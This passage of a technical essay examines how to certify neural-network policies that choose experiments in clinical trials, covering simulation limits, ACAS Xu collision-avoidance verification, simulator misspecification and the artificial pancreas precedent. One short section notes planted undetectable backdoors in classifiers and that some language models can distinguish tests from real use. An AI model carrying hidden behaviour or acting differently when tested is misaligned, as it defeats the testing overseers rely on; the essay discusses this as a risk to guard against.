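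Scenarios lose their value as a test once developers have trained on them. After Matsuura and colleagues added the exponential curve to the training, for example, good results on it no longer showed how their networks would handle an unfamiliar curve. A developer who retrains after a failed test therefore needs another set of unseen scenarios. The acceptance limits should also stay fixed between attempts, and Yuan says that deploying the dose-finding network in practice would require setting such limits in advance.

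## What an opaque policy hides from simulated testing

The Tilt-Bound holds for any fixed design, whether it is a printed rule or an unreadable network. Reading the policy may seem unnecessary if a sponsor can limit the error rate without doing so.

### The case that opacity does not matter

A certificate describes long-run frequencies, which are hard to discover by reading a rule. The wording of the 5% rule does not show that its largest error probability at the first analysis is 5.8%, and it took simulation to find where the error rate of Yang and colleagues' four-arm trial was highest. Simulation tests what a policy does, and a false claim is equally harmful whether a rule or a network led to it.

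Regulators also already deal with designs that are hard to follow. The FDA notes that many Bayesian methods rely on heavy computation such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates the posterior by drawing random samples. Nobody can tell from the protocol alone what such a design will do with a given dataset. They have to run the software, and even then the answer can depend on the random numbers. If an arm's exact posterior probability of being best is 4.9%, the 5% rule should drop it. But an estimate from 10,000 independent draws has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, so about 32% of the time it would be above 5% and the arm would be kept. A network that makes no random choices always gives the same answer for the same data.

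This argument is largely right about error rates inside the simulator. But people can discuss a Bayesian design's prior, model and threshold separately and often predict what changing each one would do, whereas a network's weights have no such separate meanings. This difference matters most when the simulations omit something.

### Histories that simulation rarely reaches

Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice after a rare history, and that history never occurs in 100,000 simulated runs. If the probability of this failure is p per run, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100,000. This is below 5% when p is more than about 3 in 100,000, so the sponsor can be 95% confident that p is no higher than that. For N runs without a failure, the limit is about 3/N, so showing with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million experiments takes about three million runs without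 one.

For Type I error, 100,000 runs are enough to make rare histories unimportant, because histories with a total probability of 3 in 100,000 can add at most 0.003 percentage points to the error rate. That limit is less reassuring if a single bad choice could kill a patient or destroy a laboratory.

The limit also applies only to experiments that resemble the simulated ones. Suppose a sponsor simulates the small trial at response rates from 50% to 90%. The chance that nobody responds in either arm before the first analysis is at most 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, so 100,000 runs would probably never include this result. In a real trial, a laboratory fault could produce it every time by recording every response as a failure. A statistician knows that the 5% rule would continue the trial, because equal counts make each arm equally likely to be best. To learn what a network would do, the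 statistician has to run it on that history. This is easy with 121 possible results, but in a larger trial somebody would first have to think of the history.

Training makes the problem worse because a network learns from simulated experiments and gets little or no practice on histories that the simulator rarely produces. A history with a probability of one in a billion would probably be absent even from the 100 million experiments that trained the largest DAD network. If the sponsor tests the network with the same simulator, the tests will miss the same histories. The network may still behave sensibly on them, but neither training nor testing gives much reason to expect it.

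### What people can do with a readable rule

A written rule can let a sponsor use monotonicity to justify simulating fewer scenarios. A false win is possible whenever the drug is no better than the standard treatment, which is true in 45 scenarios if the sponsor considers nine response rates for each arm, from 10% to 90%. Under the 5% rule, the sponsor only has to simulate the nine in which the two treatments are equally good. To see why, suppose each patient on the drug is given a random number between 0 and 1, and responds if the number is below the drug's response rate. With the same numbers, raising the rate can only turn failures into responses, and under the 5% rule an extra response to the drug can never take away a win. So for any response rate on the standard treatment, a false win is most likely when the drug's rate is the same.

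An ordinary network gives no such assurance, so its sponsor has to simulate all 45 scenarios. But this mainly adds computing time, and some written rules, such as those of the four-arm trial, don't give the assurance either.

A written rule is more helpful outside the certified region. Suppose the small trial's certificate covers response rates up to 90%, and better care then raises the rate to 95% in both arms. The 5% rule treats responses and failures symmetrically, so the chance of a false win at a 95% response rate must be the same as at a 5% response rate, namely 0.7%. A statistician can work this out without running a simulation. A network trained on rates up to 90% need not be symmetrical, and its behaviour at 95% could be quite different. The sponsor can run new simulations, but only for changes that somebody has noticed and can describe.

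People also have to work with the rule while the trial is running. In a confirmatory trial, an independent committee often reviews the interim results and recommends any adaptations. Under ICH's draft E20 guideline, sponsors should discuss the planned rules with this committee in detail and confirm its "understanding and support". They should also document the rule, for example as a formula that turns the interim estimate of the effect into a new sample size. A network is technically a formula too, but a committee cannot meaningfully agree with thousands of weights and could only study examples of the network's decisions.

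The committee's understanding of the rule matters because ICH generally recommends statistical methods that allow the committee to depart from it. In one of ICH's examples, a trial plans to choose between two doses by efficacy alone, but the interim data show similar efficacy and an unexpected safety problem at the higher dose. A committee that knows the rule doesn't use safety data can see that it should intervene. If a network recommended the higher dose, the committee would first need to know whether the recommendation already accounted for the safety problem. If the network's inputs included no safety data, a list of them would be enough to tell. Otherwise, the committee would have to guess or test the network on altered data. Overriding the network would also violate premise 1, unless the simulations had included such overrides.

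This objection is weaker for exploratory trials, where ICH says a protocol that describes general principles may be enough. Opacity even has a small advantage, because ICH warns that anyone who understands the rule and learns the new sample size can work out the interim effect, and confidential network weights would make this harder.

### Deliberately hidden behaviour and language models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can plant behaviour in it that no efficient testing of its inputs and outputs will find.

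Language models that choose experiments, like those in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, are the extreme case of an opaque policy. A DAD network receives only numbers describing designs and outcomes, but a language model reads text, so the same data in different words could lead it to choose a different experiment. Simulations would therefore have to vary the wording as well as the data. Some language models can also tell a test from real use, and if such a model behaved differently in the two, more simulations would not reveal the difference.

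### Aircraft collision avoidance

Researchers have studied a real example of these problems in aviation. Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid mid-air collisions. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a newer system, ACAS X, whose developers instead use a computer to solve a probability model of encounters between aircraft and find the policy that best reduces collisions while avoiding unnecessary alerts. ACAS X resembles a learned design policy, even without a neural network, because its developers optimise the policy against a model and test it in simulated encounters.

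ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or gives "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its policy was originally a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes as too large for older aircraft electronics. Research sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, including *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018), explored replacing the table with neural networks. An early prototype used 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together they took up less than 3 megabytes. The layer sizes imply about 13,000 weights per network.

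Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, because they could still fail on inputs between the tested points. They developed Reluplex, a program that tries to prove a statement about every input in a region.

Reluplex works on networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we know which ReLUs are active, the rest of the problem is linear, and the standard simplex algorithm can solve it. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so checking every combination could mean solving 2³⁰⁰ problems. Reluplex searches for an input that violates the statement, and at first allows the ReLUs to have inconsistent values. It repairs these one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases only if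 repeated repairs fail. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough. If the search shows that no violating input exists, the statement is true throughout the region.

Katz and colleagues tested ten statements, some of them on many networks:

| What the network should do | Result |
|---|---|
| Give "clear of conflict" a good score if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | True for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
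| Never rank "clear of conflict" worst in similar conditions | True for 1 network, false for 35 |
| Never choose "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an aircraft directly ahead (two statements) | True for all 42 networks tested on each |
| Give consistent advice in a particular region (four statements) | True for the one network tested on each |
| Never advise a strong turn if the vertical separation is large | Undecided for the one network tested |
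| With a large vertical separation, follow "weak left" only with "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network tested |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 found a violation and five ran out of time. The completed checks took about ten days of computing. Most of the violations came from 35 networks favouring the advisory they had given before, which the researchers judged acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real disagreement with the original table, which simulations had already revealed and Reluplex confirmed. The proofs rely on ordinary computer arithmetic, and although Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors, they don't claim to have ruled out a wrong answer. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) later used Reluplex to prove 177 regions safe, 52 of them only against particular wrong advisories.

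All these statements concern a single decision, and a series of sensible decisions can still end in a collision. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) points out that a safety proof must include how the aircraft move. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, included this by working backwards from all possible near-collisions, which they divided into about 1.3 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. At each earlier position, they rounded the speeds, angles and distances and ran the network to see whether it would have given the advice that led to the near-collision. They repeated this until they reached the edge of the system's range, about 11.5 miles, or found no possible earlier position.

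Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favoured the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed every command at once, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed. Even so, their method usually found a near-collision in less than a minute, and a replay without rounding confirmed it. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path when the network turned it back in. In another, the network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the other aircraft jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction, but the network received them as very different inputs, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

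The researchers also tested how well simulation would have found these failures. They ran 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions and repeated this 100 times. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 failures on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have a 32% chance of showing no failures. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was only 0.07 per batch, so most batches contained none. The random failures were also less varied than those found by the backward search. At equal altitude, they typically involved a drone at about 90 mph and another aircraft at about 680 mph, and the drone was never faster than 310 mph. The backward search found a failure with the drone at 600 mph.

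These random encounters covered the operating range evenly, so their failure rates don't predict how often real aircraft would collide. Earlier simulations used more realistic encounters and scored the system by comparing the number of near-collisions with and without it. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions. If 1,000 encounters would end in a near-collision without the system, and it prevents 950 but causes ten new ones, the total falls by 94%. The certificate should therefore report the ten new near-collisions separately, and the same applies to premise 2.

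*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) reports a similar pattern in the vertical version, which tells pilots to climb or descend. The study started from an existing proof that any advice within certain limits keeps the aircraft apart for an unlimited time, then checked whether the networks stay within those limits for all inputs when the other aircraft flies level. The networks passed for two of the eight previous advisories and failed for the other six. In one failure, the network reversed an instruction to climb, and a near-collision followed six seconds later. The study also examined an airship controller that performed very well on average, and only verification revealed that it was unsafe in large parts of its range because it could not cope with some unlikely gusts of wind.

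The original tables may not have been safe either. Teuber and colleagues note that an earlier analysis had found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe. A 2-gigabyte table is no easier to read than a network, and an optimised policy can have hidden faults in either form. The aviation evidence is therefore a stronger argument against relying on average performance in simulation than against using neural networks.

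### Remedies and their costs

A sponsor could train a readable model, such as a short decision tree, to imitate the network. If the tree only explains the network, the network can still act in ways the tree does not predict. If the tree matches 99% of the network's decisions and mismatches are independent, it would match every decision in only about 82% of trials with 20 decisions. The mismatches may also be concentrated in unusual histories, where an explanation is most useful. It is safer to run the tree instead of the network and simulate it like any other written rule. The tree may perform worse, but the sponsor can measure how much worse and decide whether readability is worth the difference.

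Giving the network less information can also make it readable. Suppose a dose-finding network's only inputs are the number of patients who have received the current dose and the number of them who had toxicities. If patients enter in groups of three and at most 12 receive any one dose, there are only 34 possible inputs. The sponsor could print the network's decision for each one in the protocol, as sponsors do with conventional designs. But the network could no longer use results from other doses, so it might choose worse doses.

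Bak and Tran's rounding is a less drastic version of the same idea. If the deployed system also rounds its inputs, it behaves like a large lookup table, and a computer can check it whatever type of network it contains. Bak and Tran proved that the collision-avoidance system with rounding is safe for drones flying at about 680 to 820 mph. The proof took 32 minutes and applies only to the version with rounding. At speeds between 650 and 680 mph, they found a failure in the original system.

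A developer can also build monotonicity into the network. If no weight between an input and the output is negative, and the network uses ReLUs, raising that input can never lower the output. In a dose-finding trial, this could ensure that an extra toxicity never makes the network less likely to lower the dose. In a two-arm trial, it could restore the argument that reduced 45 scenarios to nine. It would not justify every shortcut. The 5% rule is monotone, but its chance of a false win still rises and then falls as the shared response rate goes from 10% to 90%. The developer also has to know the right direction for each input, and sometimes there isn't one, as in DAD's source-location problem, where a strong signal could be a reason to move left or right.

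Formal verification can prove that a network follows a rule such as "never raise the dose after all three patients had toxicities". It cannot by itself prove an error rate, which depends on how probable each possible trial history is. A useless drug may beat its comparator by seven responses to three through chance, even if every decision the network made was correct. Proofs about single decisions are therefore most useful for preventing harm, and blocking dangerous actions while the experiment runs may cost a sponsor less than proving that the network never takes them.

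Size is another limitation. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs, and finding all the unsafe regions took up to five and a half hours per network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. But Yuan's dose-finding network is a transformer, which multiplies together quantities computed from its inputs, so Reluplex cannot check it directly.

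Searching for failures requires only a definition of failure and a network that runs quickly. The developer uses an optimisation program to look for scenarios or histories that cause a failure. As the collision-avoidance results show, a directed search can find in a minute failures that millions of random runs miss. But unless the search is exhaustive, finding no failures is only weak evidence that none exist. Retraining the network to fix a failure changes its weights, so any proofs about the old network no longer apply, and the developer has to repeat the simulations, proofs and search on the new network.

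## When the simulator is wrong

In the small trial, the simulator assumes that patients respond independently. Suppose the hospital treats each arm on its own ward, and the care on a ward sets the response rate of all ten of its patients at either 40% or 60%, with equal probability. The drug has no effect, and on average half of all patients respond. But the drug wins falsely at the first analysis 9.2% of the time, because its patients are sometimes on the better ward. A simulator without wards gives 5.8%, and running it a million times instead of 100,000 only makes that estimate more precise. Premise 4 is false here, although a response rate of 50% appears to be well inside the certified region.

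A written rule would suffer from the same mistake, but a learned policy depends more heavily on the simulator. DAD gets both its training data and its training scores from the simulator. If the developer also uses it to certify the network, the certificate is circular. A network trained without ward effects has had no chance to learn to guard against them, and the test can't expose this weakness because it has no ward effects either. The simulated runs depend only on the simulator, the policy and the random numbers. They would be identical whether or not ward effects exist in reality, so no analysis of the runs can show whether they do.

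### How small errors add up

Many simulators are only slightly wrong, but an experiment with many steps gives small errors many chances to matter. Total variation distance is a way to measure such errors. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, for every design and every history, the simulator's distribution for the next outcome is within a distance δ of the real one. Over T steps, the probability of any event, including a false claim, can then differ between simulation and reality by at most

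1 − (1 − δ)^T

We can see why by imagining the real and simulated experiments running side by side. If two distributions are within 0.01 of each other, we can draw one outcome from each so that the two match at least 99% of the time. As long as all the outcomes have matched, the policy receives the same history in both experiments and chooses the same design. The two experiments therefore match through all 30 steps with a probability of at least 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The policy could err whenever they don't match, which could raise its error rate by as much as 26 percentage points. A policy with a certified error rate of 2.5% could therefore have a real error rate as high as 28.5%.

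Only a particular kind of error gets close to that limit. Suppose a sensor fails on 1% of measurements and returns a reading that the simulator never produces, and the final analysis makes a false claim whenever the data contain such a reading. About 26% of experiments will include at least one failure, and 2.5% of the rest will produce a false claim anyway, so 27.9% of all experiments will produce one.

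Other errors of the same size are nearly harmless. If the outcomes follow a normal distribution and the simulator's mean is off by 0.025 standard deviations, the distance is again 0.01. Over 30 measurements, this can raise a test's error rate from 2.5% to at most 3.4%. The 28.5% is a worst case because it requires the simulator's errors to fall exactly where they change the conclusion.

Optimisation can move a policy towards designs where the simulator is wrong. Suppose that 100 designs are equally informative in reality, but the simulator estimates each one's information gain with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1 nats. The simulator will overrate the design that looks best by about 0.25 nats on average, and training will favour that design because of the error. Informative designs also often lie at the extremes, such as the highest dose or the longest delay, where the simulator's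 builders may have had little data.

The bound is more useful for showing that a certificate is fragile than for supporting one. The possible increase would stay below 0.5 percentage points over 30 steps only if the distance at each step were at most 0.00017. Ruling out a single kind of discrepancy of that size, such as a rare sensor failure, would take about 18,000 real measurements in which it never occurred.

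### Experiments designed with the wrong model

A wrong model can also lead an experimenter to collect data that hide the mistake. Suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between 0 and 1, but the experimenter assumes a straight line. The most informative places to measure a straight line are the two ends of the range. With enough data from the ends, the fitted line becomes y = x, which has a mean squared error of 1/30 over the range. Measurements spread evenly would lead to y = x − 1/6, with an error of 1/180, one sixth as large. Collecting more data at the ends doesn't help, because the line fits the average outcome perfectly at both ends and the data show no sign of a curve.

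Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this bias in 1,000 simulated experiments with 100 measurements each. When the assumed model could represent the true curve, choosing informative measurements gave accurate predictions sooner than choosing them at random, though both methods ended up equally accurate. When the model assumed a straight line but the true relationship was curved, the informative measurements led to worse predictions than random ones, and the disadvantage grew with the size of the model's error.

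In a second set of simulations, participants chose whether to accept gambles that the experimenter picked from a list of 200. The model assumed that participants followed expected utility theory, but the simulated participants followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes people's risky choices better. Random questions again did better than questions chosen to be informative. This result is closer to the situation of a learned policy than the straight-line problem is, because the best measurements in that problem don't depend on earlier outcomes, so nothing adapts.

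Sloman and colleagues also found that raising the assumed noise in the straight-line problem from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000 removed the disadvantage. Almost all of the improvement came from the model's less confident predictions rather than from the change in designs. However, the experimenter then learns less from each measurement, which is wasteful if the original model was right.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) divides the prediction error into three parts. In the straight-line example, 1/180 is unavoidable because no line fits a curve, and the other 5/180 comes from measuring only at the ends. The third part is zero here, but in nonlinear models it can be positive or negative, depending on whether fitting mistakes reinforce or offset the model's own error. The paper's method favours designs that are informative, resemble the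 conditions in which people will use the predictions, and are likely to make these two errors offset each other.

When the model was wrong, this method had the lowest prediction error in simulations of curve fitting, source location and blood sample timing. In the last two problems, its designs were also the least representative of the conditions of use, so spreading measurements evenly isn't always the right precaution.

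In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) then tried the same method on four problems with outliers or the wrong kind of noise. It did far worse than the alternatives on a drug-concentration problem, even though two of its three inventors took part in the study. Their new method gives less weight to data that look contaminated, both when choosing designs and when drawing conclusions. It generally did better than the standard method when the data contained outliers, but did worse on the drug-concentration problem when the model was right. One version, with a poorly suited setting, got worse as it collected more data. A developer who makes a policy robust to one kind of error therefore still has to test it against others.

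The simulator's prior can also be wrong. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (Go and Isaac, 2022) compares two blood tests for a condition that a doctor thinks the patient has with 50% probability. Test A almost never misses the condition, but half of healthy patients test positive. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time, whether or not the patient has the condition. With a 50% prior, both tests have an expected information gain of about 0.22 nats. If the right prior is 30%, the gain falls to 0.16 nats for test A but only to 0.18 for test B. If it is 70%, the gain is 0.21 for test A and 0.18 for test B. A cautious doctor would choose test B because its worst case is better.

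Go and Isaac extend this reasoning to whole distributions by choosing the design with the best worst-case gain over all priors within some distance of the assumed one. They treat the likelihood as certain, so their method doesn't protect against a missing ward effect. Researchers also have yet to work out how to set the distance or relate it to what they know about the model's errors, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024). *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) uses a similar worst-case approach for errors in both the data and the inference.

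If a certificate limits the largest Type I error rate, a wrong prior weakens it less than a wrong likelihood does. But a wrong prior can still produce a policy that learns slowly or stops too late.

### Learned policies in unfamiliar conditions

In *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design*, Barlas and Salako (2025) trained policies to find two hidden objects with 30 measurements, then tested the policies with one to five objects. The table shows the information gain, in nats, for the combination of algorithms they recommend overall, averaged over 20,000 simulated experiments and ten separately trained networks.

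| Number of objects | Learned policy | Random measurements | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.43 | 5.06 | 1.38 |
| 2 (as in training) | 11.77 | 7.44 | 4.33 |
| 3 | 12.14 | 8.82 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 11.83 | 9.73 | 2.10 |
| 5 | 11.45 | 10.35 | 1.11 |

The policy always beats random measurements, but with five objects its lead is only a quarter of what it was in training. The scores are lower bounds that can't exceed 13.8 nats, so they may understate the lead. They also measure how much an analyst could learn from the data if they knew the right number of objects. An analyst who still assumed two objects could confidently infer the wrong locations from the same data.

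In their second problem, where participants compare baskets of goods, Barlas and Salako doubled a noise parameter after training. The best policy's score fell by 1.4 nats, but so did the score for random questions, so the policy's lead stayed at about 3 nats. More noise made the problem harder without making the policy's questions worse. A developer can't tell from the size of a change alone how much harm it will do.

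Rankings of policies may not carry over to other conditions either. In *Sequential Bayesian experimental designs via reinforcement learning* (2022), DAD did best in the environment where it was trained, but another policy did better when the sources came from a different distribution. A sponsor who picks the policy that does best in the training simulator may therefore pick the one that depends most on the simulator being right.

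Hedman and colleagues tested Step-DAD, which retrains the policy during the experiment, in a similar way. They trained networks to find a single source, then shifted the distribution of its location away from the one used in training. As the shift grew, DAD's information gain fell to almost zero, while Step-DAD's stayed positive. They also took a policy trained to ask 20 questions about delayed rewards and had it ask 40. With retraining after questions 8 and 16, the last 24 questions yielded at least 4.2 nats of information, compared with at most 1.0 without retraining, although these estimates come from only 16 simulated histories.

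Retraining helps in these tests because real data can correct a wrong prior. But retraining uses the same likelihood, so it can't correct a simulator that has the wrong equation for how signals fade. Hedman and colleagues acknowledge that Step-DAD doesn't tackle misspecification directly. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) avoids retraining by letting the experimenter give a trained network new knowledge as an extra input, but someone must have that knowledge.

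Developers can cause a mismatch themselves by adding safety constraints after training. *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning* finds that a policy trained without constraints faces histories unlike those in its training once constraints block some of its choices. The certifying simulations should therefore include every constraint that will apply in the real experiment.

With a correct model, free extra data can't make decisions worse on average. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) points out that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong, so running an experiment and updating on the result can make decisions worse. *Deep Adaptive Model-Based Design of Experiments* (2026), which applies DAD to four systems described by scientific equations, lists misspecification among the problems it doesn't address.

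### The artificial pancreas

Diabetes research offers the closest precedent for relying on a simulator for decisions about patients. In an artificial pancreas, a control algorithm repeatedly reads the glucose level from a sensor and decides how much insulin a pump should deliver. The algorithm is therefore a policy too, although it aims to control glucose rather than learn about it. *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* explains that testing parts of the code separately isn't enough, because the danger comes from how the whole algorithm interacts with a patient's metabolism.

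In 2008 the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator, from the universities of Virginia and Padova, as a substitute for animal trials of these algorithms. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children). Equations describe how glucose and insulin move through each patient's body, and the simulator adds the errors of real sensors and pumps. It can simulate a day of treatment for one patient in under two seconds, so all 300 take less than ten minutes.

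The simulator's credibility came from comparison with real subjects. According to *Diabetes Technology*, its creators chose the virtual patients' characteristics, such as weight and daily insulin dose, to cover the wide variation among real patients. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* reports that simulated results agreed with measurements in living subjects.

Even so, *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the early versions of the simulator, from 2008 and 2013, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. Real patients' sensitivity to insulin varies during the day, and many have an early-morning rise in glucose called the dawn phenomenon, so even millions of runs on the 2008 version could not have shown how an algorithm handles either.

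A 2017 version added both effects. Its developers calibrated it with a meal test that uses three chemical tracers to follow glucose through the body, and its daily glucose curves closely matched readings from patients' own sensors. But *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version that still assumed constant insulin sensitivity, and warns that this limits what simulations of several meals can show.

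The FDA also accepted the simulator only as a replacement for animal trials. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* describes the acceptance as covering preclinical trials of "certain insulin treatments". *Diabetes Technology* warns that good performance in simulation does not guarantee good performance in patients. Simulation is useful for testing extreme situations and for rejecting algorithms that work badly. Algorithms that pass can go on to human studies, which may reveal what the simulator left out.

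Researchers have since used versions of the simulator to develop learned controllers. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* and *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* both use deep reinforcement learning. The second paper adds a conventional control method and a limit on unsafe actions. It tests its controller on ten adults and ten children from the 30 virtual patients in Simglucose, an open-source version of the simulator, and describes this as a step before research on people.

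A controller that works for ten out of ten randomly chosen virtual adults could still fail for up to 26% of such adults, at 95% confidence. With 300 successes out of 300, the limit would be 1%. Both figures assume that the developer didn't train the controller on the same virtual patients, and neither applies to real patients who differ from the simulated ones. A good result on Simglucose also doesn't show how the controller would do on a simulator with different equations.

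This precedent supports using simulation to approve a learned design policy for a small, closely supervised study. It gives much weaker support for letting the policy run a confirmatory drug trial, because there may be no later study to correct the trial's errors.

### How a simulator earns credibility

The FDA's 2023 guidance on computational models in medical device submissions describes how to assess how far a model can be trusted for a particular purpose. The sponsor first states the question the model will help answer and the model's exact role, called its context of use. The sponsor then assesses the model risk, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A riskier use calls for stronger evidence. ICH's 2024 draft guideline on modelling in drug development, M15, follows a similar approach.

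By this standard, the same simulator can be credible for one purpose but not another. Rejecting insulin controllers that fail in simulation carries little risk for patients, since a mistake would mainly mean losing a good controller. Using the same runs in place of a human trial would carry a high risk. For a learned design policy, the risk is higher when the simulated error rate is the only protection against a false claim than when other evidence also protects against one.

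Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, and validation compares the model's predictions with real measurements. The sponsor also has to show that the validation is relevant to the planned use. This is harder for a learned policy because its designs may be unlike those in earlier experiments. The sponsor can run the policy in the simulator, record the designs it chooses, and check how many fall within the range of the validation data. If 40% of the policy's doses are higher than any dose in that data, a good match at lower doses is not enough to show that the validation is relevant.

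A simulator can also pass a validation test because the test is too small to detect its errors. Suppose a simulator predicts a response rate of 30% and the true rate is 35%. A comparison with 100 real patients, at the usual 5% significance level, has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The sponsor should therefore report how large an error the validation could have missed, then include errors of that size in the certified region. Part of premise 4 then becomes a question under premise 3, which more simulation can answer. In the small trial, for example, the size of the ward effect could become another nuisance parameter, though this would require a larger grid.

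### Simulators that are themselves learned

The FDA's 2023 guidance covers models based on physical or biological principles, but not purely data-driven ones such as neural networks. Scientists can check the parts of a mechanistic model separately, for instance by measuring how fast the body absorbs insulin. A learned simulator may have no parts that correspond to measurable processes like this, and no established science supports its predictions for designs outside its training data.

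Even a large test on unseen data can miss a serious error. Suppose a drug's dose has no effect on survival, and half of the patients are severely ill. Half of the severe cases survive, as do 90% of the mild ones. Doctors give the high dose to 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones. If the records don't include severity, they show that 58% of patients on the high dose survive, compared with 82% on the low dose. A network trained on these records will predict that the low dose improves survival by 24 percentage points. New records from the same hospital will confirm its predictions, because the doctors' habits haven't changed. But when a policy assigns the doses instead, it breaks the link between dose and severity, and the predicted benefit disappears.

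A policy trained inside a learned simulator can also learn to exploit its errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes policies that perform very well in the simulator and then fail badly in the real world. A common defence is to train several simulators and look for a policy that does well in all of them. The paper instead proposes training the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy whose predicted value differs most from its real value. Training then adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. The method suits this problem because it targets the errors a policy could exploit rather than the average error. But it requires knowing or estimating how each policy would perform in reality, which is difficult if real experiments are expensive.

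In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a more ambitious kind of learned simulator called Scientist AI, which would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories that explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Unlike an ordinary simulator, which relies on one theory, the system would maintain many and express its uncertainty about them.

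That would help with certification, because a policy's error rate under each plausible theory would show how much the certificate depends on the choice of theory. An average over theories, like an average over a prior, could hide a high error rate under an unlikely theory, so the certificate should also report the highest error rate and how probable the theory behind it is.

Under the proposal, the sponsor would still have to compare predictions with real experiments, especially for the designs that the policy prefers. The true theory might be missing from the collection, or the system might give it too little weight. If the inference machine learns from data that the world model generates, it will also share the world model's errors, much as a DAD network shares its simulator's errors.

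### Testing outside the training simulator

The simplest way to avoid this circularity is to use more than one model. *Optimal experimental design* describes a method that scores designs with one model but generates the data with another. A developer could train a policy on a simulator without ward effects and certify it on one that has them. The review presents such approaches as only a partial solution, because they depend on someone being able to build a better model.

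A second team could build another simulator independently, with different equations and data. This is already possible for insulin controllers. *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* lists two alternatives to UVA/Padova, one of which includes the effects of exercise. The second simulator should not be used in training, or the policy may learn to exploit its errors as well.

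A second simulator adds more when the two teams' mistakes are more independent. Suppose each simulator has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw in the policy. If the misses are independent, both simulators miss it 4% of the time. But if gaps in medical knowledge cause both teams to miss it 10% of the time, and other misses are independent, the chance is about 11%. If nobody had discovered the dawn phenomenon, for example, no diabetes simulator would include it. Disagreement between the simulators is therefore more informative than agreement, because it shows that the result depends on an assumption somebody can investigate.

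Real experiments are the strongest check, and simulation can make a small number of them more informative. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes two ways to correct a simulated result. One assumes a limit on the gap between simulation and reality, and the sponsor must justify that limit. The other measures the gap with paired trials, such as having a robot move the same box from the same starting position in both settings.

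Suppose a laboratory policy succeeds in 90% of 100,000 simulated runs. In three of 100 paired trials, the simulated run succeeds and the real one fails, and in one trial the opposite happens. The simulator therefore overestimates the success rate by an estimated 2 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 88%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Without simulation, 100 real trials with 88 successes would have a margin of about 6 points. The correction works even if the simulator is inaccurate, and it would work perfectly if the simulator were always too optimistic by the same amount.

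Pairing is practical for a laboratory that can repeat an experiment cheaply under known starting conditions. It is of little use for a drug trial, because a trial provides only one real run of the policy, and nobody can reproduce all of a real patient's unknown characteristics in a virtual one.

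## When the world or the policy changes after approval

A simulator that describes patients accurately when a regulator approves a trial may be inaccurate a year later if standard care has improved or different patients have started to enrol. That would make premise 5 false. Premise 1 could also become false if a developer retrains the network or a supplier replaces it. Simulations easily miss both kinds of change because they normally run one fixed policy in one fixed world.

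### How a trend over time creates a false effect

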